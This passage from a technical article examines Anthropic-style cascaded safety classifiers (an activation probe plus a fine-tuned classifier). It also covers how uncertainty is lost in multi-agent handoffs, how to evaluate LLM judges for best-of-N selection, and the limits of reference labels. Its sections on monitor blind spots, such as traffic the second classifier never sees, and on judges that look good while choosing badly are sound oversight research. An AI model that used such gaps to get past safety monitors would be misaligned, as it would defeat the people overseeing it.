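2. If the score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the prompt and the response together.
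3. The system combines the two scores, as logits, and flags the exchange for refusal if the result is too high:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can allow more false positives because it escalates exchanges instead of refusing them. The system also smooths the probe's score over successive tokens to limit false alarms from single words.

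The third step keeps information that many cascades discard. Suppose the final threshold is 0 and the classifier gives an exchange a logit of −3. If the probe's logit is 1, the total is −0.8 and the exchange passes. If the probe's logit is 4, the total is 0.85 and the system flags it. A cascade that passed on only the fact that the probe had escalated them would treat the two exchanges alike. The probe's score is worth keeping because the probe and the classifier share fewer errors than two separate classifiers do. In tests on recorded exchanges, combining the two scores worked better than using either alone, and nearly equal weights were close to the best.

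Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a shadow deployment (a trial alongside the live system). The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would reach the second classifier and about 500 would be refused.

Most of the compute saving comes from the first stage. An earlier version used a small language model there, which needed about a third as much compute per exchange as the second classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic. Average compute per exchange was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the second classifier uses. With a probe that needs almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the average falls to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction in the paper.

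The improvement in refusals is harder to measure. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% for the first generation to 0.05%. But the older figure, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), is an increase in refusals, equal to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design and found that it refused 0.073% of production traffic, which would make the drop about a third. The earlier cascade without a probe refused less than either, at 0.036%. Thresholds can also transfer poorly from one dataset to another. The researchers set both the rebuilt design and a single-classifier version to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public dataset, but on production traffic the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

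Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, so it may include some correct refusals. If ten in a million exchanges were harmful and the system caught them all, 490 of the 500 refusals would still be mistakes. People would have to label a sample of the refused exchanges to find the actual proportion of mistakes.

Misses are harder to count, because the second classifier doesn't receive the 94.5% of traffic that the probe lets through. A designer can send that classifier a small random sample of this traffic and have people check whatever it flags.

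## Passing judgments between AI agents

A safety filter with a threshold can use only the score, but an agent built on a language model can also read reasons and doubts and change its plan in response. Such agents also tend to accept whatever they receive in finished form. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how they treat each other's outputs as premises, and how an error gains support when several agents repeat it or store it for later use.

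*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way that information about uncertainty is lost between agents. In confidence laundering, one component passes on an uncertain decision as a valid command, data field or fluent answer, and the next component relies on it more than it should.

### From an uncertain verdict to a printed leaflet

Suppose a judge has to mark the painkiller answer "approve", "revise" or "withhold", and its probabilities for the three are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The interface has one field for the verdict, so the software enters the most probable one, "approve". A leaflet agent reads the field and writes a leaflet saying that patients on blood-pressure tablets can take ibuprofen. An editing agent compares the leaflet with the verdict, finds no conflict and sends it to the printer. Both agents handled their input correctly, but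 the judge had assigned a 64% probability to the answer being unfit to use as written.

A judge with probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 would have produced the same field. Shi and colleagues use these two sets of probabilities for an agent choosing a search query, and point out that any confidence estimate computed from the chosen query alone must be the same in both cases. The leaflet agent could still check a drug reference, but the word "approve" gives it no reason to.

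Errors also become harder to spot as agents build on them. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested a chain of four agents that extracted figures from company filings, calculated changes, wrote a report and reviewed it. They planted 346 wrong figures after the first step. In their example, a cost of $63.1 billion became $71.2 billion. The second agent calculated an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the third attributed the increase to supply chains, and the reviewer, which had no source documents, approved the reasoning.

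GPT-4o, also working without sources, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the first agent's output and 50.9% in the final report. Part of this decline may come from errors that disappeared before the final report. In a second version of the chain, only 60.7% of the planted errors remained in the final report, even without any checks.

Checking the figures against the sources at every handoff cut error survival to 16.2%, compared with 58.4% for a single check at the end. The final check could detect errors but not correct them, so Singh and Pawar overstate the result when they conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. A more useful result for designers is that the check at the first handoff caught 75.4% of the errors, while all three checks together caught 76.9%.

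### What a 0.7 refers to

Adding a confidence number to the verdict helps only if the next agent knows how to interpret the number. Xia and colleagues describe an uncertainty signal by its value and five other properties: what it is about, what decision it will serve, where the system records it, whose uncertainty it expresses, and who acts on it.

Suppose a second draft of the painkiller answer includes the kidney warning, and the judge reports a 0.7 probability that a pharmacist would approve it. Each row of the table changes one property and keeps the probability at 0.7.

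| Property | Original meaning | Changed meaning | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is about | This draft | A leaflet based on the draft | The leaflet may contain claims that the judge never saw |
| Decision it serves | Choosing which drafts a pharmacist reads first | Publishing without review | Ranking needs only the right order, while publishing needs an accurate probability |
| Where the system records it | The working data for this request | A memory that many agents share | The 0.7 outlives the draft and the medical guidance behind it |
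| Whose uncertainty it expresses | The judge's | Pharmacists', 30% of whom would object | More research could settle the judge's doubt but not the pharmacists' disagreement |
| Who acts on it | A publisher that earns 1 for a good answer and loses 4 for a bad one | A publisher that earns 1 or loses 1 | The first needs more than 0.8 and holds the draft back, while the second needs only 0.5 and publishes it |

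Some of these changes in meaning are legitimate. In an example from Xia and colleagues, an assistant checks whether an employee may approve a laptop purchase for a contractor. The software first uses the model's uncertainty about its draft to choose the next step. That uncertainty then becomes a warning to the employee that the policy may not cover contractors, and repeated cases become evidence for an audit. The system states the new meaning at each stage.

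Mistakes arise when a signal's meaning changes and nobody records the change, for example when a verifier's score for one step of a task is treated as evidence that the whole result is right. More detailed signals could prevent some of these mistakes, but Xia and colleagues note that they are harder to pass on, because the receiving component may have no way to use them. They also find that few systems specify what an agent should do with a signal it receives.

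### Four things a handoff can carry

**A confidence number** takes only a few tokens, and any program can compare it with a threshold. It shows how uncertain an agent is but not why, and the right response depends on the reason. If the request is ambiguous, the agent should ask the user a question, but if the search results are weak, it should search again. The number is also often unreliable. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that answers directly when its confidence is high enough and uses tools otherwise. This rule needs calibrated confidence, which is difficult to obtain when agents use tools. According to the survey, some planning systems also search through possible plans using a model's scores for its own steps, and researchers rarely check whether those scores are calibrated.

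Written caveats can preserve the source of the doubt in a sentence or two. But a model's "probably" may not reflect its internal confidence, according to work cited in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). Caveats also tend to disappear when another model rewrites the message. In the long chains of AI agents in *Lost Before Translation* (2026), places, organisations and central figures survived, while hedges and quotations were quickly lost. A budget described as "likely to increase" could end up described as one that will increase.

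How much information is lost depends on which component rewrites the judgment. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) examined whether claims marked as unverified kept that status when rewritten. Summarizers lost it in 10% to 13% of outputs, and five methods of compressing an agent's memory lost it in 36% to 90%. Sometimes the output still mentioned that verification was unavailable, but only as a general remark next to a claim stated as fact.

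A caveat may have little effect even when it is passed on intact. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), agents acted on a plain assertion 85% of the time, on one marked as hearsay about half the time, and on a claim that was itself tentative less than 25% of the time. Responses to hearsay also varied by model. When a claim included the phrase "I heard", a Claude Sonnet model never acted on it, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so 85% of the time. The paper therefore recommends making the claim itself tentative instead of labeling it. For the painkiller answer, "the dose limit may be wrong" is safer than "the dose limit is correct (unverified)". *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) also seeks a remedy in how a system records what it was told.

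Fixed fields can help preserve the facts in a message, depending on the model that relays it. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, sent messages containing twelve facts through six agents in a row. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format. Ordinary prose with an instruction to include every fact and copy names and numbers exactly did best, keeping all the facts and using 26% fewer tokens than JSON with fixed fields. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, JSON lost 4.7 percentage points between the first and last agents, compared with 21.8 for unconstrained prose. But the small model had already lost a fifth of the facts when it first converted the message to JSON, and prose with the copying instruction still retained more facts at the end.

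Zeng's experiment tested facts such as names, quantities and deadlines, so it doesn't show that expressions of doubt survive equally well. The result may also depend heavily on the instruction to be accurate. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) argues that agents in an earlier experiment relayed information faithfully because of such an instruction. A designer can avoid the problem by having ordinary software copy the caveats at each handoff, so that no model rewrites them. But copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng replaced a name with a wrong one halfway along the chain, the wrong name reached the end in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format.

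**The alternatives considered**, with their probabilities, let the next agent change the verdict when it learns something new. Suppose the leaflet agent finds that the dose limit in the original painkiller answer is wrong, and that this finding is ten times as likely for answers that deserve "withhold" as for the others. Bayes' rule raises the probability of "withhold" from 0.30 to

0.30 × 10 / (0.30 × 10 + 0.70) = 0.81

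An agent that receives only the word "approve" cannot make this calculation. A list of probabilities is short when there are three possible verdicts, but an open question can have any number of answers, and the right one may not be on the list. An "other" category can hold the remaining probability, but it doesn't supply the missing answer.

**Internal model states** are the activations a model computes while it forms a judgment. Shi and colleagues describe several ways to use them. Software can convert them into a risk score, as the probes on judge activations did, or into a few vectors that it adds to the next model's input. It can also pass part of the internal state directly to the next model. Direct transfer can preserve uncertainty that is missing from the judge's written output, but it requires access to both models' internals and usually extra training, and people cannot read the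 result. Stored states may also become unusable when either model is updated.

### How much more internal states carry

Shi and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen-1.5B, which answered questions from the HotpotQA dataset using web search. It answered each question 20 times, and the researchers grouped answers with the same meaning. If a share pᵢ of the answers fell into group i, the *semantic entropy* was

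H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when all the answers agree and increases as they diverge. Questions with high entropy counted as uncertain. A second component had to identify the uncertain questions from what it received. AUROC in the table is the chance that this component ranked an uncertain question above a certain one.

| What the second component received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
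| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and internal states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Internal states clearly worked best, but the experiment doesn't show that a single number can't convey the uncertainty. The correct labels came from a single number, the semantic entropy. If the first model had sent that number instead of the worse score used in the experiment, the second component could have ranked every question perfectly. Computing semantic entropy takes 20 answers, so estimating it from the internal states may take less computation, but the software could then send that estimate as an ordinary score.

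About 79% of the questions were uncertain by the paper's stricter definition. If the accuracy figures used the same labels, always guessing "uncertain" would have been as accurate as using the written description. The test measures how much the model's answers vary, not whether they are right or whether the next agent makes a better decision.

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later system by the same group, comes closer to testing decisions. It splits each question between two agents running the same model. The first agent sees private evidence and forms a set of possible answers. For each answer, it sends a probability and a short vector, often 64 numbers, made from its internal states. The second agent never sees the private evidence. It receives new evidence in stages, and a small trained network updates the probabilities and, on some tasks, the vectors.

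In one example, the first agent gave answer D a probability of 0.92 and the correct answer, B, 0.05. The probability of B rose to 0.77 after the second agent received a worked solution, and to 0.87 after a check of that solution.

Shi and colleagues tested what the vectors added by replacing them with other kinds of handoff and comparing the final answers, using Qwen3-8B. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly. The "Simpler network" version also omits the vectors and uses a standard neural network of about the same size to combine the first agent's probabilities with the new evidence.

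| Task | First agent's answer | Probabilities only | Probabilities, simpler network | 128-token text summary | Probabilities and internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 70.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no, several steps) | 65.2% | 66.7% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 75.2% |
| MMLU mathematics | 89.5% | 89.8% | 87.9% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| HotpotQA | 47.9% | 47.3% | 48.2% | 49.6% | 51.4% |

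Internal states beat probabilities alone on every task, by 1.6 to 8.5 percentage points. Some of that lead came from the network that used the information. On BoolQ, switching to the simpler network closed almost two-thirds of the gap without sending any more information.

LProp's lead over a short text summary was only 0.6 to 1.9 points, and it may not be reliable. Shi and colleagues retrained LProp for this comparison, and the version in their main results answered fewer questions correctly than the text summary did (348 versus 352 on StrategyQA and 281 versus 285 on MMLU). The experiments therefore give fairly good evidence that a handoff should carry more than probabilities, but weak evidence that the extra information has to be internal states.

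LProp also used 61.2% fewer tokens on average than a method that stores written explanations and has the model reflect on them. A 128-token summary would also avoid using most of those extra tokens. LProp needs training examples for each task, and its vectors don't transfer between models. On HotpotQA, it can recover a correct answer only if the first agent had already listed it. Text and probabilities are the practical choice for agents from different companies, or for any system that people have to audit.

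### A record for the medicine verdict

The leaflet system could replace its single verdict field with a short record. For the original painkiller answer, "approve" was the most likely verdict, but its probability of 0.36 is far below the 0.8 that the stricter publisher requires. The decision therefore becomes "revise". The record could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Rule for the receiving agent |
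|---|---|---|
| Decision | Revise | Don't use the answer until the judge has approved a new version |
| Probability and event | 0.36 that a pharmacist would approve this exact text | Use the text unchanged only above 0.8, and discard the number after any edit |
| Main reason | No warning that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys when taken with losartan and a diuretic | Add the warning and request a new judgment |
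| Not checked | Dose limit, because the judge had no drug reference | Look up the limit, or send the answer to a pharmacist if no reference is available |
| Runner-up verdict | Withhold, 0.30 | Switch to this verdict if the dose limit is wrong |
| Judge version | Model, instructions and an identifier for the text | Count repeated records from the same judge about the same text as one piece of evidence |
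| Calibration data | 500 answers about adults' medicines, labelled by pharmacists, for this judge version | If the version differs or the patient is a child, ignore the probability and ask a pharmacist |

The rules matter as much as the entries, because a caveat is useless if it triggers no action. Agents can also lose corrections. In 32.7% of the cases where Singh and Pawar's checks caught a wrong figure, the check removed it but the next agent did not carry forward the attached correction, leaving a gap. Ordinary code should therefore enforce the rules that need no judgment, such as comparing the probability with 0.8, matching the judge version and blocking publication while the dose is unchecked. The language model can do the rest, such as writing the warning.

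The stated reason may not be what caused the verdict, but the agent can still check whether the kidney warning is missing. If the warning is there, the agent should return the record to the judge instead of adding a second warning.

A record like this takes perhaps 150 tokens, compared with one or two for "approve". If nobody can write a rule for a field, a designer can shorten the record by moving that field to a log for auditors. The "not checked" field should stay. A blank there could mean that the judge checked everything or that it failed to fill in the field, so the software should accept only an explicit "none" as a sign that nothing remains to be checked.

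## Testing what an interface loses

A fuller record is worth sending only if the receiving system makes better decisions with it, so a test of an interface has to measure those decisions. Most checks on judges instead compare the judge's scores with reference scores, usually human ratings, across a whole dataset, but a judge can do well on that comparison and still choose badly.

### Choosing the best of four answers

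*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a system that picks the highest-scoring of several answers. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each prompt from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the system broke ties at random. Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, a level many teams would accept.

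The system's choices were much less impressive. *Recovery* is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks)

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, while guessing would find it for 25%.

In the paper's example, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives them all the same score. The system picks at random and gets 0.7425 on average, so recovery is zero. If the judge gave the top score to only the first two, the average would be 0.80 and recovery would be 0.0575/0.1575, or 37%.

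The overall correlation was misleading because most of the variation in scores was between prompts (74% for GPT-5 and 81% for the reference). A judge that gave 90 to every answer to an easy question and 60 to every answer to a hard one might correlate well with the reference, but it could never tell which answer to a question was best. The *within-prompt correlation*, which removes this effect by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores, was only 0.27 for GPT-5.

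In the idealised case where quality and scores are normally distributed and never tie, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation ρ. An answer whose score is s standard deviations above average has an expected quality ρs standard deviations above average, so the judge's winner is on average ρ times as far above average in quality as the true winner. For five judges tested on 500 of the prompts, recovery was within 6 percentage points of this prediction.

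| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Landesberg suggests that picking the best of four becomes useful at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. This is a rough guide at best. By the paper's conversion table, a correlation of 0.17 should be enough for 25% recovery, but GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27 and reached only 21.0%.

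The choice of test answers can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, although it was no better at telling the original four answers apart. A designer should test with answers that are as similar to each other as the ones the system will choose between.

### Ties and direct comparisons

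GPT-5 gave the same score to both answers in 67% of pairs, and for 99% of prompts at least two answers shared the top score. Some of these ties were probably right, because two of the four answers came from the same model with the same instructions, and the reference scores also tied in 16.1% of pairs.

GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible values, so coarse scores looked like the obvious cause. Forcing the scores onto a 20-level scale left recovery at 20.7%, the same as for the raw scores on those prompts. This is unsurprising because the raw scores already had about 20 levels, and the experiment can't show what a finer scale would add.

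The number of levels on a scale also overstates how many a judge effectively uses. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) had three judges score 15,406 answers in several formats. It then divided 1 by the probability that two random answers get the same score, which gives the number of equally used levels that would produce as many ties. By this measure, the 0–100 scale had 7 to 10 levels and the 1–5 scale had 3 or 4. The top score was tied in 77% to 78% of prompts when judges could only accept or reject, compared with 40% to 47% on the 0–100 scale.

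These ties can be hard to see in some common statistics. Suppose the true order of three answers is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B and rejects C. A system that picks one of the accepted answers at random will choose A only half the time. Yet the judge scores 0.82 on Kendall's τ-b, a measure of agreement between rankings, because τ-b partly discounts tied pairs. The judge scores 0.67 on τ-a, which counts the tied pair as a missed ordering. Of the five formats in the experiment, accept-or-reject ranked first by τ-b for two of the three judges and last by τ-a for two of the three.

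Asking a judge to compare two answers directly avoids most ties. On 7,000 matched pairs, Landesberg found that GPT-5 produced ties 59.8% of the time when it scored the answers separately and 3.9% when it compared them directly. Recovery rose from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2% with direct comparison. When GPT-5's separate scores tied but the reference scores differed, its direct verdicts were 78.5% accurate, so it could detect differences that its scores did not show. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful answer.

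Results with four answers were weaker. Combining the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3% on 3,741 prompts, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. When Landesberg ran all six, direct comparison recovered less than separate scores did, with 12.3% against 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and 68.6% against 79.8% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. It also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's recovery was so far above its 21.0% in the main test that the two results are hard to compare. A designer should test direct comparison on the number of answers the system will use before adopting it.

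A forced choice can also produce a winner where the judge has no real preference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found an average gap of only 0.19 points out of 10 between GPT-4o-mini's scores for paired answers, and its choices between nearly equal answers often flipped when repeated. The order of the answers also affects the choice. In a tournament that always showed earlier-listed answers first, Gondara and colleagues found that Nemotron picked the first of four answers 67.5% of the time, while DeepSeek picked the last 44.6% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders reveals the bias. If v₁ and v₂ are the judge's margins in favour of the answer shown first in the two orders, (v₁ + v₂)/2 is the preference for the first position, because any real preference between the answers cancels out.

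### The add-back test

The same principle applies to any consumer, whether it selects answers, blocks messages or writes leaflets. A designer can measure what an interface loses by letting the consumer decide with and without the missing information:

1. Log the full judgment for a random sample of real cases, including the score distribution, the reasons, the caveats and the text that the judge read.
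2. Let the consumer decide each case once from the score and once from the full record. Tune its rules for both versions on separate labelled cases, so that a badly set threshold doesn't make the score look worse than it is.
3. Have people find the right outcome for the cases where the two decisions differ. Where the decisions are the same, so are the payoffs, and those cases need no labels.
4. Add up the differences in payoff and subtract the extra cost of writing, sending and reading the record.
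5. Return to the bare score and add back one element at a time, then try combinations, because two elements may carry the same information.
6. Repeat the test when the judge, the task or the traffic changes.

If the consumer is a language model, some of its decisions will change from run to run, and the designer can count these changes by running it twice on the same scores. The designer can also swap in reasons from a different case, as in the tests of written feedback, to check whether the content of the reasons affects the decisions.

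The test compares two interfaces, so it can't detect a bad answer that the consumer publishes either way. To follow the overall share of bad answers between tests, a designer can correct the judge's verdicts for its known errors. If a share θ of answers is bad, the judge flags a share

q = θ · TPR + (1 − θ) · FPR

where TPR is the share of bad answers it flags and FPR the share of good ones. If it flags 20% of answers, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, then θ is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate all three rates together from a few human labels and many judge labels. Limiting the judge's error rates to a range that the human labels support makes the estimate more stable when labels are scarce.

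### Possible gains and actual gains

A consumer may gain nothing from an element because the element is useless or because the consumer uses it badly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, give a way to tell these apart. They define the value of a signal V, on top of the information D already in an agent's decisions, as

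R(D, V) − R(D)

where R is the expected payoff of an ideal decision maker with that information. To estimate it for an interface, a designer can put the score in place of D. They train one model to predict the outcome from the score and another to predict it from the score plus the new element, take the best action under each prediction, and compare the payoffs. The comparison needs cases that neither model trained on, because a long text lets a model memorise the answers.

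If this ideal gain is near zero, the designer can leave the element out. If the ideal gain is large but the real consumer gains little, the consumer needs better instructions or a fixed rule. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that people may misread extra information or give it the wrong weight.

This gap is common with explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites an analysis of 106 studies of people making decisions with AI help, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. It also proves that an explanation computed only from a model's input and prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision maker who has both. A leaflet agent that can read the whole painkiller answer could in principle notice that the kidney warning is missing, so the judge's reasons help only if the agent would otherwise overlook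 the omission.

A judge's stated uncertainty can be more useful than its scores alone for deciding which prompts to send to the reference. Landesberg asked the judge for a 95% range around each score and sent the quarter of prompts with the widest ranges to the reference for a better choice. Routing by range width achieved 26% of the improvement that perfect routing would have made over random routing, compared with 5% for routing by the gap between the top two scores. The ranges helped even though they contained the right value only 74% of the time.

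### A thousand invented cases

The publisher from the earlier example earns 1 for each good answer and loses 4 for each bad one. The numbers here are invented. The publisher uses only the scores to choose which answers to publish, and it publishes 700 of 1,000 answers about medicines. Of those, 630 are good and 70 are bad, so it earns 630 − 280 = 350.

With the full record, the publisher changes 90 decisions. It holds back 60 answers that it would have published, 40 of them bad, and publishes 30 that it would have held back, 27 of them good. The gain is

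40 × 4 − 20 + 27 − 3 × 4 = 155

Pharmacists had to check only those 90 answers to find this out. The table shows what happens when the designer adds each element back separately. Costs are in the same units as the payoff and cover all 1,000 answers.

| Added to the score | Bad answers newly held back | Good answers newly held back | Good answers newly published | Bad answers newly published | Gain | Extra cost | Net gain |
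|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | 20 | 10 | 22 | 2 | 84 | 5 | 79 |
| Reasons | 12 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 41 | 40 | 1 |
| List of unchecked claims | 25 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 10 | 78 |
| Distribution and unchecked claims | 38 | 18 | 24 | 2 | 150 | 15 | 135 |
| Full record | 40 | 20 | 27 | 3 | 155 | 55 | 100 |

The full record does better than the score alone, but the distribution and the list of unchecked claims together do better still. Adding the reasons to those two raises the gain by only 5 and the cost by 40, so the designer should keep the reasons in a log. A system that repairs answers might need the reasons more than anything else.

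The gain of 155 has a standard error of about 27, so the full record clearly helps. The extra 5 from the reasons could be due to chance, because the standard error of that difference would be about 7 even if the two interfaces led to different decisions on only eight answers, the fewest that fit the table. The result also depends on the payoffs. If the penalty for a bad answer were 1 instead of 4, the same decisions with the full record would gain only 44, less than the record's cost. The publisher should also change its decisions in that case, so the designer would have to rerun the test.

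### What to publish with a score

A score that other teams will use should come with enough information for them to tell whether it suits their decision. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides 45 questions on five cards, covering a judge's context, criteria, development, set-up and evaluation. The questions include how software computes the final score, whether results are available for separate groups of cases, what the limitations are, when the owner will re-evaluate or retire the judge, and what harm could follow from using the results in decisions.

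None of the 45 questions asks directly about ties or recovery, so a designer should add some measurements:

- **How the score was made:** the score range, the rule for extracting the score, and whether an average score came from token probabilities or from the scores the judge wrote. Liu and colleagues consider this the minimum in their work on JudgeMoE, which combines several judges' score distributions.
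- **Ties and failures:** the probability of a tie, the share of outputs that the software could read and, for comparisons, how the designer balanced the order of the answers. These follow the recommendations of Gondara and colleagues.
- **Results for the actual decision:** for selection, Landesberg recommends overall correlation, within-prompt correlation, recovery and the share of prompts where the judge picks the best answer. A filter needs its error rates at the threshold in use.
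- **The source of the reference labels:** who the raters were and what instructions they had.

If the owner also stores the score distributions, other teams can try new ways of combining them without running the judges again.

### Judges used in training

These tests keep the judge and the answers fixed, whereas training changes the answers in response to the score. A judge that passes can still be over-optimised. Training on its scores may also be slow, as it was with the perfectly accurate reward model in the experiments by Razin and colleagues.

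Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found a similar mismatch when they trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions. The judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the ratings agreed with labels from three stronger models less often than the true-or-false marks did in all four training settings. The ratings still produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, though most of the improvements were small. Ratings led to fewer identical rewards within a group of answers, so GRPO had more differences to learn from.

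Public benchmark scores are also only a rough guide to how well a reward model will work in training. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies of similar quality. The highest-scoring models often failed to help when they came from a different base model than the policy.

A loss at the selection stage may not affect the trained model. Gondara and colleagues compared scoring formats that selected mostly different training examples, but no format produced detectably better models. With 300 test prompts, the experiment could not reliably detect differences in win rate smaller than about 3 to 5 percentage points. A designer who plans to train on a score should therefore train a small policy with each candidate interface and have people compare the outputs.

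### The limits of reference labels

Every test in this section requires a standard for which answers are good, and that standard usually comes from people who have already reduced their judgments to a number. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with the two groups of people who rated the 1,600 summaries in SummEval. The judge's scores correlated with the average ratings of three experts at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the criterion, and with those of five crowdworkers at 0.03 to 0.07.

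The crowdworkers agreed with each other about as well as many expert panels do, so they were not answering at random. Their ratings varied with the article, while the experts' ratings also distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts saw each other's scores before a second round. A stronger judge would not remove the difference between the two groups, so a designer has to choose whose ratings matter for the decision.

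Asking raters to choose one option loses information too. Suppose a rater and an AI judge both think that a comment could reasonably count as toxic or not toxic. The rater, forced to choose, marks it "not toxic", while the judge marks it "toxic". The usual check counts this as a disagreement, although both would accept either label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The usual check selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several reasonable labels.

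They suggest letting raters mark every option they find reasonable. If pharmacists rated the painkiller answer this way, a designer could see whether those who gave it a 2 and those who gave it a 4 really disagreed, or whether most of them would have accepted a 3.
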